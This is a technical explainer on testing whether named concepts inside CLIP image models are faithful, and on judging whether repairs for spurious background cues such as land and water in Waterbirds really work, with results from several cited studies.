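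If a head really deals with locations, removing it should make CLIP worse at recognising where a photo was taken. Switching off the location heads in a ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy at naming the country from 22.81% to 14.09%, while switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. This is the best evidence that the heads' names mean something, but it doesn't show which aspect of a place the location heads respond to. They could be responding to architecture, vegetation or the language on signs.

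Larger models lost less, even though they had less duplication of concepts among their consistent heads, according to *Concept consistency score*, Thoughtworks' summary of the research. Having several heads for each concept, so that one can replace another, therefore doesn't seem to explain the smaller loss.

A consistent head can also carry a spurious association. Madasu and colleagues gave CLIP the names of 104 occupations and measured how unevenly racial groups were represented among the best-matching faces. Switching off the consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 reduced this unevenness from 64.61 to 55.55. It also fell in four of the other five models and rose slightly in the fifth. But the bias tests didn't compare these results with switching off random heads, so the drops might only reflect the models getting worse at matching faces to jobs.

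### Changing one property to test a name

A component that has learned to recognise cardinals will match the annotation "red crest" very well, as the crest score did in the earlier example. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising the bird from recognising the property by changing the property while keeping the bird the same.

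Researchers trained autoencoders on the embeddings of a CLIP ViT-L/14. For each annotated property, they selected up to three components whose activating photos overlapped most with the photos that had the property. An image-editing model then changed one property in a photo, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and people discarded the failed edits. If these matches are right, the "spotted" components should switch on and the "plain" ones should switch off. The score is the average change in activation in the first group minus the average change in the second.

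Suppose that, over 100 such pairs, the "spotted" group switches on 40 times and off 5 times, and the "plain" group switches off 30 times and on 5 times. The average changes are +0.35 and −0.25, which gives a score of 0.60. A group that responds only to the species would score about 0, because the species stays the same.

The score fell to about zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations. On the bird photos, two common measures barely distinguished the trained autoencoders from these controls. One of those measures rates how similar a component's most activating images are.

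A good match with the annotations did not guarantee a good score on the edited pairs. Klotz and colleagues tried four kinds of autoencoder with between 128 and 4,096 components. For the kind that Dreyer and colleagues used, matches on bird photos kept improving up to 2,048 components, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then dropped sharply. In a second test, which removed objects from everyday scenes, larger autoencoders again tended to match the annotations better but respond worse to the edits. A larger autoencoder has more components that happen to coincide with a property.

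The results don't transfer directly to autoencoders that have 30,000 components and learned from many more images, but they are a good reason to test the names of those components in the same way. The edits may also change more than the breast, although components matched to other properties stayed fairly stable.

Passing this test doesn't show that a component affects the label, because the test involves no class names. To check that, a tester can run the removal test suggested for EZPC's concepts on a component that passes, this time subtracting aⱼdⱼ from the class token's vector and using another component with a similar activation as the control.

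## Find out whether the right concept is missing or outweighed

Removing a component can also help explain a wrong label. Suppose CLIP labels a duck on a lawn as a landbird. The core feature may be *missing*, meaning that the image vector holds nothing that distinguishes ducks from landbirds. Fixing that takes a different model or clearer photos. Or the core feature may be *outweighed*, meaning that the vector holds the duck's features but the lawn has more influence on the label. In that case, better wording or removing the lawn's contribution may be enough.

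### What removal does in each case

Suppose the "waterbird" score minus the "landbird" score is the sum of a part from the bird and a part from the lawn. CLIP answers "waterbird" if the total is positive. These scores are invented:

| | Duck's features missing | Duck's features outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| From the bird | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| From the lawn | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.06 (landbird) | −0.02 (landbird) |
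| Total without the lawn | −0.01 (landbird) | +0.03 (waterbird) |

If the right features are missing, the −0.01 is the same for every bird, so CLIP would now classify them all as landbirds. In the truck and melanoma classifiers, the right features were present but outweighed, since both classifiers could still classify the images after a repair made them less sensitive to the misleading cue.

One corrected photo proves little, because its label could be right by luck. A whole test set can rule out a missing feature, sometimes without any repair. Suppose the vectors hold nothing that distinguishes the two kinds of bird. Among photos with land in the background, CLIP must then call the same share s of each kind "waterbird", so its accuracy is s on waterbirds and at most 1 − s on landbirds. Apart from chance variation, the two accuracies can't add up to more than 100%, and worst-group accuracy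 can't exceed 50%. For the CLIP model that Ranasinghe and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, the two accuracies add up to 119.8%, so its vectors did hold usable information about the birds.

### Removing background concepts from the vectors

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed background concepts from the image vectors of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and reclassified the images.

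1. Find 50 directions, at right angles to one another, that account for as much as possible of the variation in a dataset's image vectors.
2. Rotate the directions together until each image scores highly on only a few of them. Each rotated direction cⱼ is a concept, and an image vector is approximately Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ, where αⱼ is the amount of concept j.
3. Compare each concept with text descriptions that combine a type of bird with a type of background. If the best matches share a background but name different birds, treat the concept as spurious.
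4. Set αⱼ to zero for the spurious concepts, add up the rest, and compare the result with "a landbird" and "a waterbird".

The statistical part of the study tests whether the vectors have any structure for step 2 to find. It compares them with randomly rotated copies, which have no preferred directions. Vectors of ImageNet photos differed clearly from their rotated copies, while vectors of pure noise images did not. This is good evidence that the directions aren't just noise, but it doesn't test whether their names are accurate.

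| | Original vectors | All 50 concepts | Spurious concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA, average | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23% | 3.83% | 18.8% |

Zhao and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 22.6 percentage points and that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy fell by 17.8 points. In relative terms, worst-group accuracy rose by 59% and the gap shrank by 38%.

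The middle column is a useful control because it shows that reducing the vectors to 50 concepts barely helped the worst group on Waterbirds. The study doesn't report the effect of removing the same number of other concepts, which would show whether the choice of concepts mattered.

On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the suspected cue was eyeglasses, the repair made little difference. Worst-group accuracy rose by 0.9 points, of which 0.7 came from the reduction to 50 concepts. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from 7.0 to 7.5 points because average accuracy rose by more.

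Accuracy tripled on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photos from automatic cameras, but recall, the share of a class's photos that CLIP labels correctly, averaged only 0.006 across the 182 classes. Giving every photo the same label would yield an average of about 0.0055. The higher accuracy could therefore have come from choosing one common label more often, without CLIP getting any better at recognising animals.

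### Changing only the wording

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, leave the image vectors alone and choose the wording of the label texts. Their method has 80 templates, such as "a bright photo of a [class]". For each photo, it computes the separation of every template j:

σⱼ = maxᵢ cos(v, tᵢⱼ) − minᵢ cos(v, tᵢⱼ)

Here tᵢⱼ is the text vector for class i in template j. The method then uses the template with the largest separation to label the photo.

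In the theory of Ye and colleagues, bias means that a spurious feature is so closely tied to an image and a label text that taking the feature into account hardly changes the text's probability. They prove that if land is tied in this way to "landbird" and to a photo of a waterbird, CLIP will favour "landbird". They also argue that a biased template brings the two labels' probabilities close together, so a large gap suggests less bias.

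That last step doesn't follow from the proof, which assumes that the probability of the correct label is close to zero. The two labels would then be far apart, with the wrong one scoring higher. The separation score also doesn't use the correct answer. If one template gives a duck 0.25 for "waterbird" and 0.24 for "landbird", and another gives it 0.22 and 0.27, the method picks the second template and gets the label wrong.

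The case for the method therefore rests on its results. Ye and colleagues tested three CLIP models and two similar ones on four datasets. In PACS, objects appear as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four photo collections. These are averages over the five models:

| Dataset | Average, ordinary wording | Average, SAGE | Worst group, ordinary wording | Worst group, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
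| Waterbirds | 84.1% | 88.9% | 36.7% | 44.9% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 80.6% |
| PACS | 96.2% | 96.6% | 75.5% | 81.9% |
| VLCS | 76.1% | 75.8% | 23.0% | 33.8% |

Some of the gain on Waterbirds came just from changing the wording. As a control, Ye and colleagues picked one of the 80 templates at random, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.1%. Selecting the template by separation added the other 4.8 points. But for the CLIP ResNet-50, selection by separation did worse than a random template, at 41.3% against 45.8%.

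Changing the label texts doesn't change the image vector, so if new wording makes CLIP better at telling the birds apart, the vector already held the necessary information and the old texts made poor use of it. But worst-group accuracy can rise without CLIP getting better at telling the birds apart.

### What a successful repair proves

A repair can raise worst-group accuracy just by shifting every photo's scores towards one label. In this invented example, CLIP starts with an overall bias towards "landbird", and the repair cancels it by adding the same amount to every "waterbird" score. The scores are normally distributed within each group, and the repair doesn't change the background's influence.

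| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | 82% | 95% |
| Waterbirds over land | 38% | 66% |
| Landbirds over land | 99% | 95% |
| Landbirds over water | 86% | 66% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 38% to 66%. The accuracy gap between backgrounds shrinks for waterbirds, from 44 points to 29, but grows for landbirds, from 13 points to 29. If CLIP had come to rely less on the background, both gaps should have shrunk. Average and worst-group accuracy alone can't show whether it did.

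Such a shift might also reconcile SAGE's gains with Dreyer and colleagues' finding that better label texts did not improve AUROC for spurious features. Adding the same amount to every photo's score changes some labels but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the photos stay in the same order.

A repair that reduces reliance on the background doesn't show that the remaining concepts are faithful. Once water is removed as a cue, the label might depend on how much of the frame the bird fills. The repair also doesn't test whether the removed concepts are named correctly. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), removing land concepts such as "bamboo" raised a linear classifier's accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 60%. The gain would have been the same if the concept called "bamboo" had responded to green stripes.

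### Why a repair can fail

In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) removed a single background direction from each Waterbirds image vector, then used ordinary zero-shot classification. They took the direction from a text or a picture of scenery.

| Direction removed | ViT, worst group | ViT, average | ResNet, worst group | ResNet, average |
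|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67% | 90.41% | 36.14% | 92.89% |
| Text for land or water | 17.45% | 86.31% | 26.64% | 92.07% |
| Text for the type of place, such as "lake" | 46.57% | 89.43% | 44.24% | 93.09% |
| Picture of a random scene | 42.68% | 90.56% | 48.29% | 90.65% |
| Picture of the photo's own background | 55.45% | 87.55% | 75.23% | 87.65% |

The last row shows that the vectors did contain information about the birds, though someone who tried only the text for land or water might have concluded otherwise. Dai and Joshi conclude that text is impractical for this kind of repair, but their results are more mixed, because the more specific texts helped both models.

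A repair can also fail because the two features are entangled, with overlapping directions. Suppose the background direction is (1, 0) and the bird direction is (0.8, 0.6). Removing the background direction leaves only (0, 0.6) of the bird. If the label text points along the original bird direction, the bird's contribution falls from 1 to 0.36. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023) suggests that associations in the training data mix CLIP's vector for "land" with other concepts.

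A more direct way to check the vectors is to train a linear classifier on them, giving extra weight to the rarer combinations of bird and background. In Dai and Joshi's experiments, this gave worst-group accuracies of 85.67% for the ViT and 80.37% for the ResNet, so missing information didn't cause the zero-shot failures. If worst-group accuracy had stayed near 50%, the feature would probably have been missing, or at least not readable by a linear classifier.

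A feature can be partly missing. *FairerCLIP* (2024) reports weaker results when its repair is applied to CLIP's ResNet-50, and attributes them to that model's vectors holding less information about the target than those of ViT-L/14.

### Knowing what to remove

Most of these repairs require someone to identify the shortcut first. Zhao and colleagues needed descriptions of backgrounds, and the method in Dai and Joshi's last row needed the exact picture behind each bird. SAGE doesn't require the shortcut to be identified, but it doesn't show which cue was at fault.

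*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. On Waterbirds, its method raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 31.93% to 83.33%, and the average from 83.72% to 89.57%. The method compares each test image with 56 reference photos from each combination of bird and background, and lowers a combination's score if the image is unlike that combination's photos. A second version uses CLIP to predict the backgrounds of the reference photos, but still requires their classes and a list of backgrounds to consider.

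The researchers call this zero-shot because they don't train the model, but the reference photos strongly affect the label. The method divides each score by a measure of dissimilarity raised to the tenth power, so raising that measure from 1 to 1.1 divides the score by about 2.6. CLIP's cosines for competing labels usually differ by a much smaller factor. The result is further evidence that the vectors hold information about the birds, but it shows little about how CLIP uses that information when it has only the label texts.

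### When the average falls

A model that relies more on the object can become less accurate on average, because it loses the correct answers it got from the background. When Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds from the Waterbirds photos, accuracy rose for birds on mismatched backgrounds but fell for waterbirds over water in all three models they tested. When they instead removed each background's direction from the ResNet's vectors, accuracy rose 39 points for the worst group but fell five points on average.

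The drop in average accuracy also depends on how researchers weight the groups. With the usual Waterbirds weights, a classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

A falling average isn't evidence of a good repair either. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* introduces RoboShot, which uses a language model to list harmful and helpful concepts, then removes the harmful ones from the image vectors and strengthens the helpful ones. In the comparison by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, RoboShot raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 31.93% to 45.17% but lowered average accuracy from 83.72% to 64.43%. A fall that large could have happened because the method removed information about the birds or shifted predictions in general towards one label.

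Average accuracy does not have to fall either. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), researchers chose ten components in each model that they had linked to location but not to birds. They replaced each component's output with its mean over the dataset, and both average and worst-group accuracy rose in every model. Using the mean rather than zero keeps the component's typical contribution, which makes a general shift towards one label less likely.

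The loss in average accuracy may also depend on how much information the vectors contain about the object. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues) compared ordinary linear classifiers on CLIP's vectors with ones retrained to give more weight to rare groups. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 45.64% to 73.22% but lowered its average accuracy from 94.08% to 83.82%. The ViT's worst-group accuracy rose from 57.91% to 89.69%, while its average accuracy barely changed, from 97.60% to 97.80%.
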